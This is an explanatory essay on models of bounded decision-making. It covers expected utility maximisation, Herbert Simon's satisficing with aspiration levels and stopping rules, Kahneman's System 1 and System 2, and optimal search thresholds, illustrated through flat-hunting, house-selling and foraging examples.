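# Satisficing, Maximising, and Fast and Slow Thinking as Models of Bounded Decision-Making

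## What do "satisficing", "maximising", "System 1" and "System 2" mean?

Satisficing means searching until an option meets a set standard, then taking it. Maximising means choosing the option with the highest value of all those available. The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" to the study of decisions in the 1950s, arguing that people have too little time, information and computing power to choose as economic theory supposed. System 1 and System 2 are later labels from psychology for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Both pairs of terms now describe how limited minds or machines make decisions.

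Someone renting a flat in a new city could maximise or satisfice. As a maximiser, she would list every flat on the market and work out what living in each might be like, including what could go wrong, such as a noisy neighbour, a landlord who sells up or a steep rent rise after a year. She would score each outcome, weight it by how likely it is, add up the results for every flat and rent the one with the highest total. As a satisficer, she would first decide what she will accept, say a rent of at most 1,200 euros, two rooms and no more than forty minutes to work. She would then view flats in whatever order the agents offer them and rent the first that meets all three criteria, without checking whether the next is nicer. If she found none in three weeks, she might raise her limit to 1,300 euros.

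### Maximising expected utility

The standard account of maximising, for an agent who cannot be sure how things will turn out, is expected utility theory. "Utility" here is a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome; it need not stand for money or pleasure. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

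$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

O is the set of possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, or any of the top acts if several tie.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4. So to choose, she needs to know how much better one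 outcome is than another, as well as their order.

Where would such numbers come from? In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived them from preferences between gambles, or "prospects", with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out one version of their conditions:

- The agent's preferences are complete (of any two prospects she prefers one, or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, she prefers P to R).
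- If she ranks Q between P and R, there is some gamble between P and R that she finds exactly as good as Q.
- If she prefers P to Q, she still does so after each has been mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect.

For anyone who meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The theorem describes only the pattern of her preferences, so she could fit it without ever calculating expected utilities. Many economists have been content with that. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) recounts Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic so long as its predictions are accurate enough. Simon wanted a model of how people actually arrive at a choice, and for that purpose it matters a good deal whether anyone could do the calculation.

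Maximising demands a lot as a procedure. Simon set out its requirements in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and again in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The agent must know every option open to her, and must know or be able to work out what each may lead to. Simon pointed out in 1955 that this excludes unforeseen consequences. She must also attach a probability to each outcome and rank all the outcomes, however unlike one another, on a single consistent scale. The lecture added that she must be certain of how she will value them in future. She must then do the calculations. In 1955 Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people do, or can, perform these computations in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind.

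A person can fail to meet the requirement of a complete ranking without seeming irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jane, an electrician who has never given much thought to becoming a singer or an astronaut. She does not prefer either career to the other. She is not indifferent between them either, because if she were, a bonus of 100 dollars for singing would make her prefer singing, and it doesn't. A common reply is that her preferences need not be complete as they stand, provided that she could fill in the gaps without giving up any preference she already has. On this view Jane is rational, but until she fills in the gap, she still has no ranking of the two careers.

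The computing requirement troubled even Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave the theory one of its standard forms. Suppose someone must bet on a digit far along in pi. The digit follows logically from things she already knows, so she would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to a paradox, but could not prove it.

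### Satisficing and bounded rationality

Bounded rationality is Simon's term for rational choice by agents with limited information, time and computing capacity. In his Nobel lecture, Simon traced these limits to three causes: people do not know all the alternatives, are unsure about relevant events in the world, and cannot calculate all the consequences. He did not mean that people are irrational. A renter who cannot view four hundred flats has a good reason to take an adequate one.

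Besides satisficing, Simon used the term for replacing a broad goal with tangible subgoals whose achievement people can observe, and for dividing a decision among specialists. Satisficing is the procedure for searching for options, and it has two parts, an aspiration level and a stopping rule.

The aspiration level is the minimum that the agent counts as good enough. It may be a single figure, such as the lowest price a seller will take for a house, or a separate limit for each attribute, such as the renter's limits on rent, rooms and travelling time. With separate limits, she doesn't have to decide how many minutes on the bus a second bedroom is worth, as a maximiser must in order to give each flat an overall value. Satisficing therefore makes ranking easier as well as search. In Simon's models, the aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

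A stopping rule determines when a search or a stretch of thinking ends. "Stop at the first flat that meets the standard" is a stopping rule. So is "view ten flats, then take the best of them", which uses no aspiration level. Satisficing is distinctive because the agent uses the same standard to end the search and to pick the option. If she judges on a single scale and has not changed her aspiration level, the option she takes will also be the best she has seen, because every earlier one fell short. Artinger and colleagues report that Simon came to think "best so far" summarised the idea better than "good enough".

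Not all writers keep to this meaning. In its loosest use, "satisficing" covers any way of deciding without optimisation. Artinger and colleagues could not find that use in Simon's early papers, though it does appear in his later ones. In his Nobel lecture, Simon also says that business planners facing problems too complicated to solve exactly can satisfice either by finding the optimum for a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. But a planner who computes the exact optimum of a simplified model is maximising inside that model and needs no aspiration level. Only the planner who accepts a satisfactory solution is doing what the renter does. The difference matters when comparing satisficing with maximising, because almost every real decision counts as satisficing under the loose definition.

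### Risk, ambiguity, uncertainty and intractability

An agent may fall short of what maximising requires because of her situation as well as her abilities. Artinger and colleagues, building on Savage's terms, sort situations by what the agent can know or compute.

Under risk, a decision-maker knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. When she bets on a fair die, for example, she can put the numbers straight into the formula.

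Under ambiguity she knows the options and the outcomes but not the probabilities. The usual example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are white or yellow in unknown proportion. It seems reasonable to prefer betting on red over white, and also to prefer betting on "white or yellow" over "red or yellow". Yet no single set of probabilities supports both choices. The first makes sense only if the probability of white is below one third. "White or yellow" has a probability of exactly two thirds, so the second makes sense only if yellow is below one third, which puts white above one third. Savage thought people with both preferences were making a mistake, but others have concluded that the theory is too strict.

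Under uncertainty, the agent cannot list in advance everything that might happen, so she cannot assign a probability to every possible outcome. Savage's example was planning a picnic, where things can happen that nobody could have foreseen. Some economists call this "radical" or "fundamental" uncertainty.

An intractable problem is well-defined, but no feasible computation can find its best solution. Chess has fixed rules and no chance or hidden information, so in principle there is a best move in every position. But it has roughly $10^{120}$ possible games, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, and no person or machine can search them all. An agent can therefore have all the relevant information and still lack the computing power to find the best solution. Artinger and colleagues also class scheduling and capital budgeting as intractable.

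Economists often use "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, and in everyday English "uncertainty" covers risk as well. The distinction matters because an agent who faces ambiguity could still go through every option and outcome, and might get by with a rough guess at the odds. Under uncertainty, better guesses at the odds would not help her if the event that ruins the picnic was never on her list. According to Artinger and colleagues, Savage himself excluded both intractable problems and cases like the picnic from the scope of expected utility theory.

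Most real choices involve several kinds of uncertainty. The renter may have decent figures for burglaries in the district, which makes burglary a matter of risk. She knows that the landlord might sell but has no idea how likely that is, which is ambiguity. Within two years, the flat may also have become unbearable for a reason that never occurred to her when she signed.

### System 1 and System 2

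The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the terms "System 1" and "System 2" famous with his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). *Of 2 Minds*, a chapter from that book, describes System 1 as operating quickly and automatically, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control, and System 2 as handling mental work that takes effort and attention. Answering 2 + 2 is a typical System 1 task, because the answer comes to mind whether one wants it to or not. Kahneman's example for System 2 is 17 × 24. Most people see at once that this is a multiplication problem and that 123 cannot be the answer, but to reach 408 they have to work through the steps in order and remember the intermediate results, which takes too much attention to do safely while turning across heavy traffic. Practice can move a task from System 2 to System 1, so a chess master may immediately see a strong move that a beginner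 has to work out.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, distinguish System 1 from System 2 by whether they need working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they are using it. System 2 processing needs working memory and allows a person to think through hypothetical situations without confusing them with the real one. System 1 processing does not need it and runs autonomously. Evans and Stanovich treat the other familiar contrasts (fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, biased and correct) as typical differences, not defining ones, so a person can deliberate and still get the answer wrong.

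Kahneman calls System 1 and System 2 "fictitious characters", a storytelling device, and says that neither is located in any one region of the brain. Stanovich introduced the labels in 1999 as neutral names for two sets of properties. He and Evans have since replaced them with "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing, because "System 1" suggests a single mechanism, but many different mechanisms do automatic work, from inborn responses to well-practised habits.

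Satisficing and maximising describe when an agent stops looking and what she takes when she does, while System 1 and System 2 describe how she processes information. The renter who satisfices may walk into a flat, feel at once that it will do, and sign. Or she may check each of her limits in turn, with a tape measure and a bus timetable, and sign when the last one is met. In both cases she stops at the first flat that meets her standard, but she reaches her decision through quite different thinking. We can't tell from the definitions alone whether quick thinking and satisficing tend to go together in practice.

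## How does Simon's satisficer decide?

In his 1955 paper, Simon simplified the components of expected utility theory into a procedure that a person could carry out. He based the simplifications on what he called "casual empiricism", meaning everyday experience of how people choose, and did not claim that everyone uses all of them all the time.

### A pay-off with two values

Simon's model starts with A, the set of all options open to the agent. She considers only a smaller set of these, Å. For someone looking for a flat, A contains every flat to let in the city, while Å might contain only those that one website lists in three districts. Each option *a* has a set of possible outcomes, $S_a$, and a pay-off function V gives every outcome a value.

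In expected utility theory, V can take any number of values. Simon reduced them to two: 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. A man selling his house might draw the line at 15,000 dollars, and that price is his aspiration level. The agent then decides in two steps. She picks out a set of outcomes S′ that would all satisfy her, and she looks for an option that can lead only to outcomes in that set:

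$$S_a \subseteq S', \quad \text{where } V(s) = 1 \text{ for every } s \text{ in } S'$$

If the satisficer finds an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, she needs no probabilities, because it doesn't matter which outcome occurs. But this test is so strict that a renter who counted everything that could go wrong, including the landlord selling up, would reject every flat in the city. In practice she has to ignore some possibilities, and Simon gave no rule for choosing which.

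One objection is that a seller who would be content with 16,000 dollars would still rather have 25,000. Simon replied that buyers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each offer before he hears the next, so he may never have both prices to choose from. He also argued that if extra money matters much less beyond a certain point, two values may approximate the seller's preferences well enough. The second reply doesn't apply to a seller who values the last thousand dollars as much as the first.

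The agent also has less to find out when pay-offs take only two values. The renter can pick a flat that looks promising and investigate it closely, without learning much about the others. Once she knows it is satisfactory, more information cannot improve her choice, since no outcome has a pay-off above 1, so she never has to estimate what it would take to gather more.

Simon thought that chess players often choose their moves in this way in the middle game and endgame. White picks a move that might lead to a clearly won position and then works through Black's replies. If one of them spoils the win, White drops the move and tries another. Simon tested the idea on two middle-game positions. He estimated that there were about $10^{24}$ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight for each player, or roughly thirty choices per move. With his procedure, he had to examine fewer than 100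 lines in each position.

This was a very rough estimate. It appears in a footnote and covers only two positions, and Simon did not report how good the chosen moves were. He also recognised that the saving depends on the game. A player can search this way only if he can recognise a fair share of the winning positions as clearly won, and Simon accepted that in the opening the player might need a general score for positions instead.

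### Several standards without a common scale

Often an agent cares about several things that she cannot easily add together. Simon's example was comparing two jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. For such cases he replaced the single pay-off with a list, $V_1, V_2, \ldots$, and gave each item its own minimum, $k_i$. An outcome is satisfactory if

$$V_i(s) \geq k_i \quad \text{for every attribute } i$$

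Each attribute keeps its own units, like the renter's limits on rent, rooms and travelling time, so the agent needs no common scale.

Simon used the same condition for two other problems. When a group decides, each $V_i$ can stand for one member's pay-off, and an option passes if it gives every member at least their minimum. When one person is unsure what an option will lead to, each $V_i$ can stand for the pay-off in one possible outcome. An option that passes then guarantees that person at least the minimum pay-off, whichever outcome occurs.

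The drawback is that a strength in one attribute cannot make up for a weakness in another. If the renter's limit is 1,200 euros, she will reject an otherwise perfect flat at 1,201 and accept a dull one at 1,199.

### What happens when too few or too many options pass

Nothing so far ensures that exactly one option will pass. There may be none, or there may be dozens.

If there are dozens of options, the agent examines them in sequence and takes the first that is good enough. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another. Simon admitted that it was hard to predict which checkmate the player would find, because there was no theory of the order in which people examine their options. A house sale is easier to predict because the buyers arrive in a definite order.

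If nothing passes, the agent can lower her aspiration level, much as a used-car dealer cuts the price of a car that hasn't sold. As the level falls, more options become acceptable, so she is likely to find a solution eventually. A rise in the level affects only later choices, because she ends each search at her first success. A renter who finds a suitable flat on her first day may ask for more the next time she moves. If that keeps happening, her standard will rise until very few flats meet it and the solution is nearly unique. Simon described his principle for lowering and raising the level as vague.

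She can also keep her standard and widen the set of options she considers, for example by looking in a fourth district. When satisfactory options are plentiful, she narrows the set again. Simon informally observed something similar when he gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options he had given them and tried to invent safer ones.

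Simon called an agent more persistent the more she widens her search rather than lowering her standard. She could work out the best degree of persistence if she could measure the pay-offs and the cost of finding options on one scale. Simon covered such a case in an appendix, where a house seller knows how likely each offer is, but his main argument was that people usually lack such knowledge. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) uses both adjustments, to the search and to the standard, to turn his account into an algorithm.

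### A worked example

Suppose every flat a renter views is within her budget, and she wants at least 60 square metres of floor area and a journey to work of at most 40 minutes. After every two failed viewings, she lowers the required area by 5 square metres but keeps the 40-minute limit.

| Viewing | Floor area | Travelling time | Area required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 m² | 20 min | 60 m² | Too small |
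| 2 | 65 m² | 55 min | 60 m² | Too far |
| 3 | 52 m² | 25 min | 55 m² | Too small |
| 4 | 58 m² | 45 min | 55 m² | Too far |
| 5 | 51 m² | 35 min | 50 m² | Accepted |

She takes the fifth flat, although the third was larger and closer to work. She rejected the third because she still wanted at least 55 square metres when she saw it. If her standards had been fixed, any flat better in both respects than the one she accepted would also have passed. If the third flat is still free, she should ring the agent before she signs. Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option does not cover returning to an earlier one, and a house seller often can't return to an earlier offer because that buyer has gone elsewhere.

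The order of the viewings also matters. If she had seen the same five flats in reverse, she would have rejected the 51-square-metre flat at the first viewing and still not have chosen a flat after the fifth.

A more persistent renter might keep to 60 square metres and, after the fourth failure, start looking across the river. If the first flat she saw there had 62 square metres and a journey of 38 minutes, she would have done better than the first renter with the same number of viewings. But she might also have viewed ten more flats and found nothing. Lowering the required area might not work either. If no flat in the city were within 40 minutes of the first renter's work, she would keep searching however small a flat she was willing to accept.

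### An organism that looks for food and water

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how simple an agent's way of choosing could be while still allowing it to survive. He imagined an organism that at first needs only food. It lives in a maze of branching paths, with food at a few of the junctions, and can see only a few moves ahead. When it is hungry, it wanders at random until it sees food, then goes straight there and eats. Once it has enough energy, it rests. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* treats that energy level as an aspiration level that works as a stopping rule, because the organism stops exploring once it reaches that level.

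Its chance of survival depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the proportion of junctions that have food.
- *d* is the number of paths leading onwards from each junction.
- *v* is the number of moves ahead that the organism can see.
- *H* is the number of moves it can make between meals without starving.

Each move brings $d^v$ new junctions into view, and the chance that none of them has food is $(1-p)^{d^v}$. The organism needs *v* moves to reach food at the edge of its sight, which leaves $H - v$ moves in which to spot some. The probability that it starves before its next meal is therefore

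$$Q = (1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^{v}}$$

and the probability that it survives is $1 - Q$.

Suppose that one junction in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each junction, and the organism can see three moves ahead and has 100 moves to spot food. Each move reveals 1,000 new junctions, so it sees 100,000 in all, and Q, the chance that it spots no food, is $0.9999^{100{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 1 in 10,000.) If it could see food only on reaching it, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any in 100 moves. In this example, seeing three moves ahead is enough to keep the organism alive without a plan for the whole maze.

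The same organism would soon die in a poorer environment. If food were ten times scarcer, its chance of starving before the next meal would be about 37 per cent. The formula also assumes that food is spread at random and that the paths never rejoin. If they did, the organism would see some junctions more than once and find food more slowly.

The organism can look for water in the same way if it has a separate store for each need. It explores when either store runs low. If both are low, a simple order of priority is enough, such as first seeking whichever will run out sooner.

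Simon concluded that such an organism needs no utility function. A utility function covering food and water would show how much extra water makes up for a smaller meal, but the organism never has to make that exchange. It has to keep each store above its own minimum, and once a store is full, more of the same is no use to it. The renter's limits on area and travelling time are separate in the same way. This rule works well as long as the organism can usually meet both needs in time. If trips for food regularly left too little time to find water, setting priorities would not be enough to keep the organism alive.

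Simon also turned the maze into a short story, "The Apple". Its hero, Hugo, lives alone in a castle whose glass doors open in only one direction and let him see five or six rooms ahead. A few rooms have a table laid with food. At first he eats whatever he finds, searching for about three hours a day, which leaves ten hours for wandering and daydreaming. One day he walks past a meal because the bread is dark rye and he has imagined white French bread. He later develops a taste for ripe olives as well, and his searches take longer.

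The castle has as much food as before, but fewer of its tables now satisfy Hugo. In the formula, a higher standard has the same effect as a smaller *p*. Hugo can cope with this at first because he has many idle hours, but the organism in the poorer maze could not.

### What the model leaves open

As the flat-hunting example showed, the order of search can determine which option the agent takes, or whether she finds one at all. When the world doesn't fix that order, the model can't predict it. Simon also didn't specify where the first aspiration level comes from, or how far and how fast it should move.

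It is also unclear what an agent should change when a search fails. She might revise her beliefs, as well as her standard or the set of options. *Satisficing search versus aspiration adaptation in sales competition* (2011) describes an experiment in which two competing sellers each state the profit they hope to make. When a seller's choice, expectations about the rival and profit target are inconsistent, the seller has to change at least one. Simon added that experience can change the pay-offs, since an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese".

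In *Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, the German economist Reinhard Selten (1996) described the adjustment of standards in more detail, giving a more formal version of a model that he and Heinz Sauermann had published in 1962. The agent has several goals, each with an aspiration level that she can move up or down in steps. If she can achieve all her current levels together, she tries to raise the most urgent one by a step. If that is not feasible, she tries the next most urgent. If she cannot achieve her current levels, she lowers the level of the goal she is most willing to compromise on. She stops when her levels are achievable and she cannot raise any of them further.

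Suppose the renter knows that she can get 50 square metres within 40 minutes of work, and that space is her most urgent goal. She would see whether she could get 55 square metres within the same 40 minutes. If she couldn't, she would keep to 50 and see whether she could cut the journey to 35. She needs to know which improvement she wants next, but she still doesn't need a fixed rate of exchange between space and time. Unlike the satisficer of 1955, who stops at the first satisfactory combination, she keeps raising her levels until she can raise them no further.

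Selten also allowed the resources used in deciding, such as time, to count as goals. He handled uncertainty by adding goals about risk, such as a limit on the agent's chance of making a loss.

His theory assumes that the agent can tell which combinations are achievable, but a renter new to the city may have to view many flats to find out. It also assumes that the agent starts with her levels from the previous period. That makes sense for a firm that sets targets every year, but a first-time renter has no previous level and must take one from elsewhere, perhaps from what her friends pay.

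## Is satisficing only maximising with the cost of search counted in?

Someone who sells her house to the first buyer with a good offer may be maximising. Waiting for a higher offer would have cost her weeks of mortgage payments, so stopping early may have had the highest expected utility. Many economists and philosophers conclude that satisficing makes sense only as part of a larger plan to maximise. But "satisficing" covers three different claims: that a person's utility has only two values, that she stops searching at the first acceptable option, and that she would turn down a better option even if she could have it at no cost. The argument from search costs applies mainly to the second claim.

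### When a threshold is the best policy

Simon made a version of the argument himself in the appendix to his 1955 paper. In his example, a man selling his house sets an acceptance price each day. If any offers beat it, he takes the highest, and otherwise he waits until the next day. Simon showed that if the seller knows how likely each offer is on each future day, the seller's best acceptance price today is what he can expect to get by waiting and setting his later prices as well as possible.

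He can find these prices by working backwards from the last day, when he will accept any offer. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between 200,000 and 300,000 dollars. On the last day he can expect 250,000, so on the day before he should refuse anything less than that. Two days before the end he should hold out for 262,500, and three days before for about 269,500. His standard falls as the deadline approaches, much as a satisficer's does after a run of failures, but he could have calculated all four prices before the first offer arrived.

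Simon's seller pays nothing for each day he waits, but the economist George Stigler included the cost of search in *The Economics of Information* (1961). Sellers often ask different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, for example, Chicago dealers quoted between 2,350 and 2,515 dollars for one model of Chevrolet. A buyer can expect to find a lower price by asking more sellers, but each extra inquiry saves her less than the one before. If half the sellers charge 2 dollars and half charge 3, the lowest price she can expect to find is 2.50 after one inquiry, 2.25 after two and about 2.13 after three. Stigler's advice was to search until the next inquiry would cost as much as it is likely to save. This rule determines how many sellers she asks before buying from the cheapest.

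She can usually do better by deciding after each offer whether to go on. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, a survey of the economic literature, set out the standard result. The searcher pays a fixed cost *k* for each look, which brings her one offer at random from a distribution that she knows and that does not change. Her best policy is to accept the first offer that is worth at least a certain amount, which economists call her reservation value. If she doesn't mind whether she gets her money now or later, the reservation value *R* satisfies

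$$\int_R^{\infty} (y - R)\,dF(y) = k$$

where *y* is the value of an offer and *F* is the distribution of offers. The left-hand side is what one more look would gain her on average if she already held an offer worth *R*, counting any lower offer as no gain. At the reservation value this gain exactly equals the cost of looking, so she has nothing to choose between stopping and going on.

Suppose a seller faces the same range of offers as before, from 200,000 to 300,000 dollars, but has no deadline. Each new offer costs her 2,000 dollars in mortgage payments and upkeep while she waits for it. On a scale where 0 stands for the lowest possible offer and 1 for the highest, a look costs 0.02, and the equation becomes

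$$\frac{(1-R)^2}{2} = 0.02$$

so that *R* = 0.8, or 280,000 dollars. One offer in five reaches that level, so she will need five on average, at a total cost of 0.10. The offer she accepts can lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1 and averages 0.9, which leaves her 0.8 after costs. The net value always equals the reservation value in this model, because she should refuse any offer worth less than she can expect from searching on, and accept any that is worth more.

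| Lowest offer she accepts | Average offer accepted | Average number of looks | Cost of looking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 3.3 | 0.067 | 0.783 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

A seller who accepts any offer above 250,000 dollars gives up 9,000 on average. One who insists on 295,000 gives up 22,500, because she pays for twenty offers to get one that is only slightly better. Under Stigler's rule, the seller would collect six offers and take the highest, for a net value of about 0.74. This is worse than using a threshold of 0.8, even if all six buyers would wait for her answer, because she would keep paying for offers after getting a very good one and would stop at six even if they were all poor.

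The reservation value also changes much as Simon expected an aspiration level to. McMillan and Rothschild show that it falls when search becomes more expensive and rises when offers vary more widely. If each look cost the seller 0.08 instead of 0.02, she should accept an offer of 0.6. They also show that a searcher whose situation stays the same will never want to go back to an offer she has refused. If search becomes more expensive as she goes on, her reservation value falls and she may well want to go back, just as the renter had reason to ring about the third flat once she had lowered her standards.

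A threshold can be the best policy even when searching is free and the searcher doesn't know how good the options are likely to be. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews a known number of applicants, say 100, in random order. She can rank those she has seen, but must hire or reject each one on the spot. She wants the best of the hundred and counts anyone else as a failure. She should pass over the first 37 and then hire the next applicant who is better than everyone before.

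To see where the 37 comes from, let *x* be the proportion of applicants that she passes over, and suppose that the best applicant comes later, at a point *t* of the way through the queue. The employer will still be looking at that point only if the best of the earlier applicants was among those she passed over, which has a probability of *x/t*. Averaged over all the places where the best applicant might be, her chance of success in a long queue is

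$$\int_x^1 \frac{x}{t}\,dt = x \ln\frac{1}{x}$$

This is greatest when *x* is 1/*e*, or about 0.37, and her chance of success is then also about 37 per cent. There is the same chance that the best applicant was among those she passed over, and she then fails because no later applicant can meet her standard.

The employer would appear to be satisficing, since she forms a standard from experience and hires the first person to exceed it. Yet the second-best applicant is worth no more to her than the worst. If the first 37 applicants are all hopeless, she will hire the next one who is even slightly better than all of them. Observers therefore cannot tell whether someone is satisficing or maximising just by seeing her stop at a threshold, which complicates experiments on how people search.

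### What the seller would have to know

Simon replied that most sellers could not work out the best threshold. The house seller in his example only had to compare each offer with the threshold once he had it, but working it out required "virtually complete information" about the offers likely in every later period. A seller without that information can start with a high price, watch what buyers offer and adjust it until he accepts an offer. Simon called this "a more bumbling kind of rationality" and thought people could manage it in a wide range of practical situations.

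Economists have recognised the difficulty too. Stigler conceded that a buyer in a completely new market has no idea how much prices vary, and so no idea how much searching would be rational. He thought buyers usually know something about price variation in advance, and left the harder case to others. When Harstad and Postlewaite took up that case in *Expected Utility-Maximizing Price Search with Learning* (1979), much of the literature still assumed that the searcher knew the distribution of prices.

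If a seller has to learn the distribution of offers while searching, the best policy may not be a threshold. Suppose she knows that the market is either quiet, with every offer at 210,000 dollars, or lively, with half the offers at 220,000 and half at 300,000. If the first offer is 210,000, she learns that the market is quiet and should accept. If it is 220,000, she learns that half of all later offers will be 300,000, so she should refuse if each further look costs 2,000 dollars. No single aspiration level would have her accept the lower offer but refuse the higher one. McMillan and Rothschild likewise note that some optimal rules have no reservation value.

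A seller who thinks she knows the distribution of offers may also be wrong. Suppose she calculates from last year's sales that she should hold out for 280,000 dollars, but buyers will now pay no more than 275,000. As long as she trusts her calculation, she will refuse every offer and pay 2,000 dollars for each refusal. A satisficer who lowers her minimum price after every few refusals will eventually sell, even if she never works out why her earlier price was too high.

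Rough guesses need not be expensive, though. In the worked example, a seller who happened to settle on 270,000 dollars would lose only about 1,700 on average compared with the best threshold. She would behave almost exactly like a maximiser but justify her price differently. A maximiser can defend 280,000 as the figure that follows from her beliefs about the market, while the satisficer can say only that 270,000 seemed fair and that she was ready to change it if nobody offered that much.

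Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, uses this difference in reasons to test whether someone is satisficing. A satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough. A sophisticated optimiser may stop at the same meal, but she does so because the expected gain from looking further no longer covers the cost of searching. Unlike the satisficer, she has to estimate her chance of finding a better meal.

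A maximiser might answer that the effort of gathering information counts too, so a seller should study the market until further study is no longer worth the trouble. The philosopher Schmidtz replies that there may be an ideal moment to stop comparing brands of toothpaste, but a shopper would have to search for that moment too, and might need information that is not worth gathering for the sake of toothpaste. Deciding how long to spend on the decision then raises the same problem.

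Schmidtz nevertheless thinks satisficing has to serve some larger purpose. He distinguishes a local optimum, such as the best possible house, from a global one, which is the best possible life. Someone who settles for an adequate house has more time for her work and her children, so a person who wants her life to go as well as possible will often satisfice in parts of it. He reports that Jay Rosenberg listed desirable features before house-hunting and resolved to buy the first house that had at least 85 per cent of them. The first house Rosenberg saw scored 85 per cent, and he bought it. He could have given good reasons for having such a rule without calculating that 85 was the best figure.

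Sometimes there is no best option. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that it is always worth waiting another day to drink it. If he always waits, he will never drink the wine, so he has to settle on some day, such as New Year's Eve. Schmidtz points out that this is still better than waiting for ever, so the immortal can defend his decision to pick a day. But he can't defend New Year's Eve as the best day, because the next day would have been better. Counting the cost of search wouldn't change this, because he already knows all his options.

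Satisficing as a stopping rule thus coincides with maximising only if the searcher knows the distribution of offers and the cost of looking, her situation stays the same, and her aspiration level happens to equal the reservation value. If she lacks that knowledge, she may still do well by stopping at the first acceptable offer, but she isn't maximising expected utility.

### A utility function with a step in it

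Simon's two-valued pay-off function provides a quicker way to reduce satisficing to maximising, without counting search costs. If a seller's real utilities were 1 for any satisfactory price and 0 for any other, she would be maximising whenever she took the first satisfactory price, because no later offer could be worth more to her.

Artinger and colleagues point out that the two values could describe a person's preferences or could be a device for coping with offers that arrive one at a time. Only the first reading turns every satisficer into a maximiser, and as a description of preferences it fits few people. When outcomes are uncertain, the expected utility of an act under such a function is simply the probability that it leads to a satisfactory outcome:

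$$EU(A) = 1 \cdot P_A(\text{satisfactory}) + 0 \cdot P_A(\text{unsatisfactory}) = P_A(\text{satisfactory})$$

Suppose a seller's aspiration level is 250,000 dollars, and she can have either a firm offer of 249,000 or a one-in-ten chance of 250,000 and otherwise nothing. She should gamble if her utility function is two-valued. That might make sense if she owed 250,000 and would be ruined unless she repaid it in full. Most people who think of 250,000 as a good price would take the 249,000.

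Someone whose utility function really had only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, would not be easy-going. She would prefer a 99.9 per cent chance of a satisfactory outcome to a 99 per cent chance, and if nothing else mattered to her, she would take any amount of trouble to gain the extra 0.9 percentage points. Simon's seller adopts two values to save himself work. Treating them as his true utilities makes him a maximiser by definition, but it also gives him preferences that he probably doesn't have.

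### Turning down a known better option

The philosopher Tucker reports a consensus that someone who does not know all her options may take the best one she knows of, provided it is good enough. Simon asked for no more than this. The seller in his appendix takes the highest offer of the day, and in a later paper Simon wrote that a firm with several satisfactory options will choose the best of those it knows. Slote (1985) goes further in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, arguing that a rational person may knowingly reject what is better for her in favour of what is good enough.

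The philosopher Slote sees nothing irrational in the choices people make in three of his examples. In the first, a house seller receives a firm and satisfactory offer. The buyer thinks the seller is away and expects no answer for several days, so the seller could wait for a better offer and lose nothing if none arrived, but he accepts at once. In the second, an office worker who is neither hungry nor full leaves a free snack in the refrigerator beside her desk, although she knows she would enjoy it. In the third, a fairy-tale hero with a single wish asks for enough money to live comfortably when he could have had a fortune. Slote calls such people moderate rather than ascetic, because they want more up to a point but have no interest in it beyond that.

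Other explanations are possible. The snack may be no good to someone who doesn't feel like eating it. The hero may be afraid of offending whoever grants the wish, or of what great wealth would do to him, as the philosopher Philip Pettit suggested. Slote agrees that people often have such motives but sees no reason to assume they always do. He compares the argument to the old claim that everyone is selfish. A woman who dies to save others may have satisfied her strongest preference, but it would be absurd to say she was seeking her own greatest good. Similarly, the hero may want only a comfortable life and still admit that he would be better off rich.

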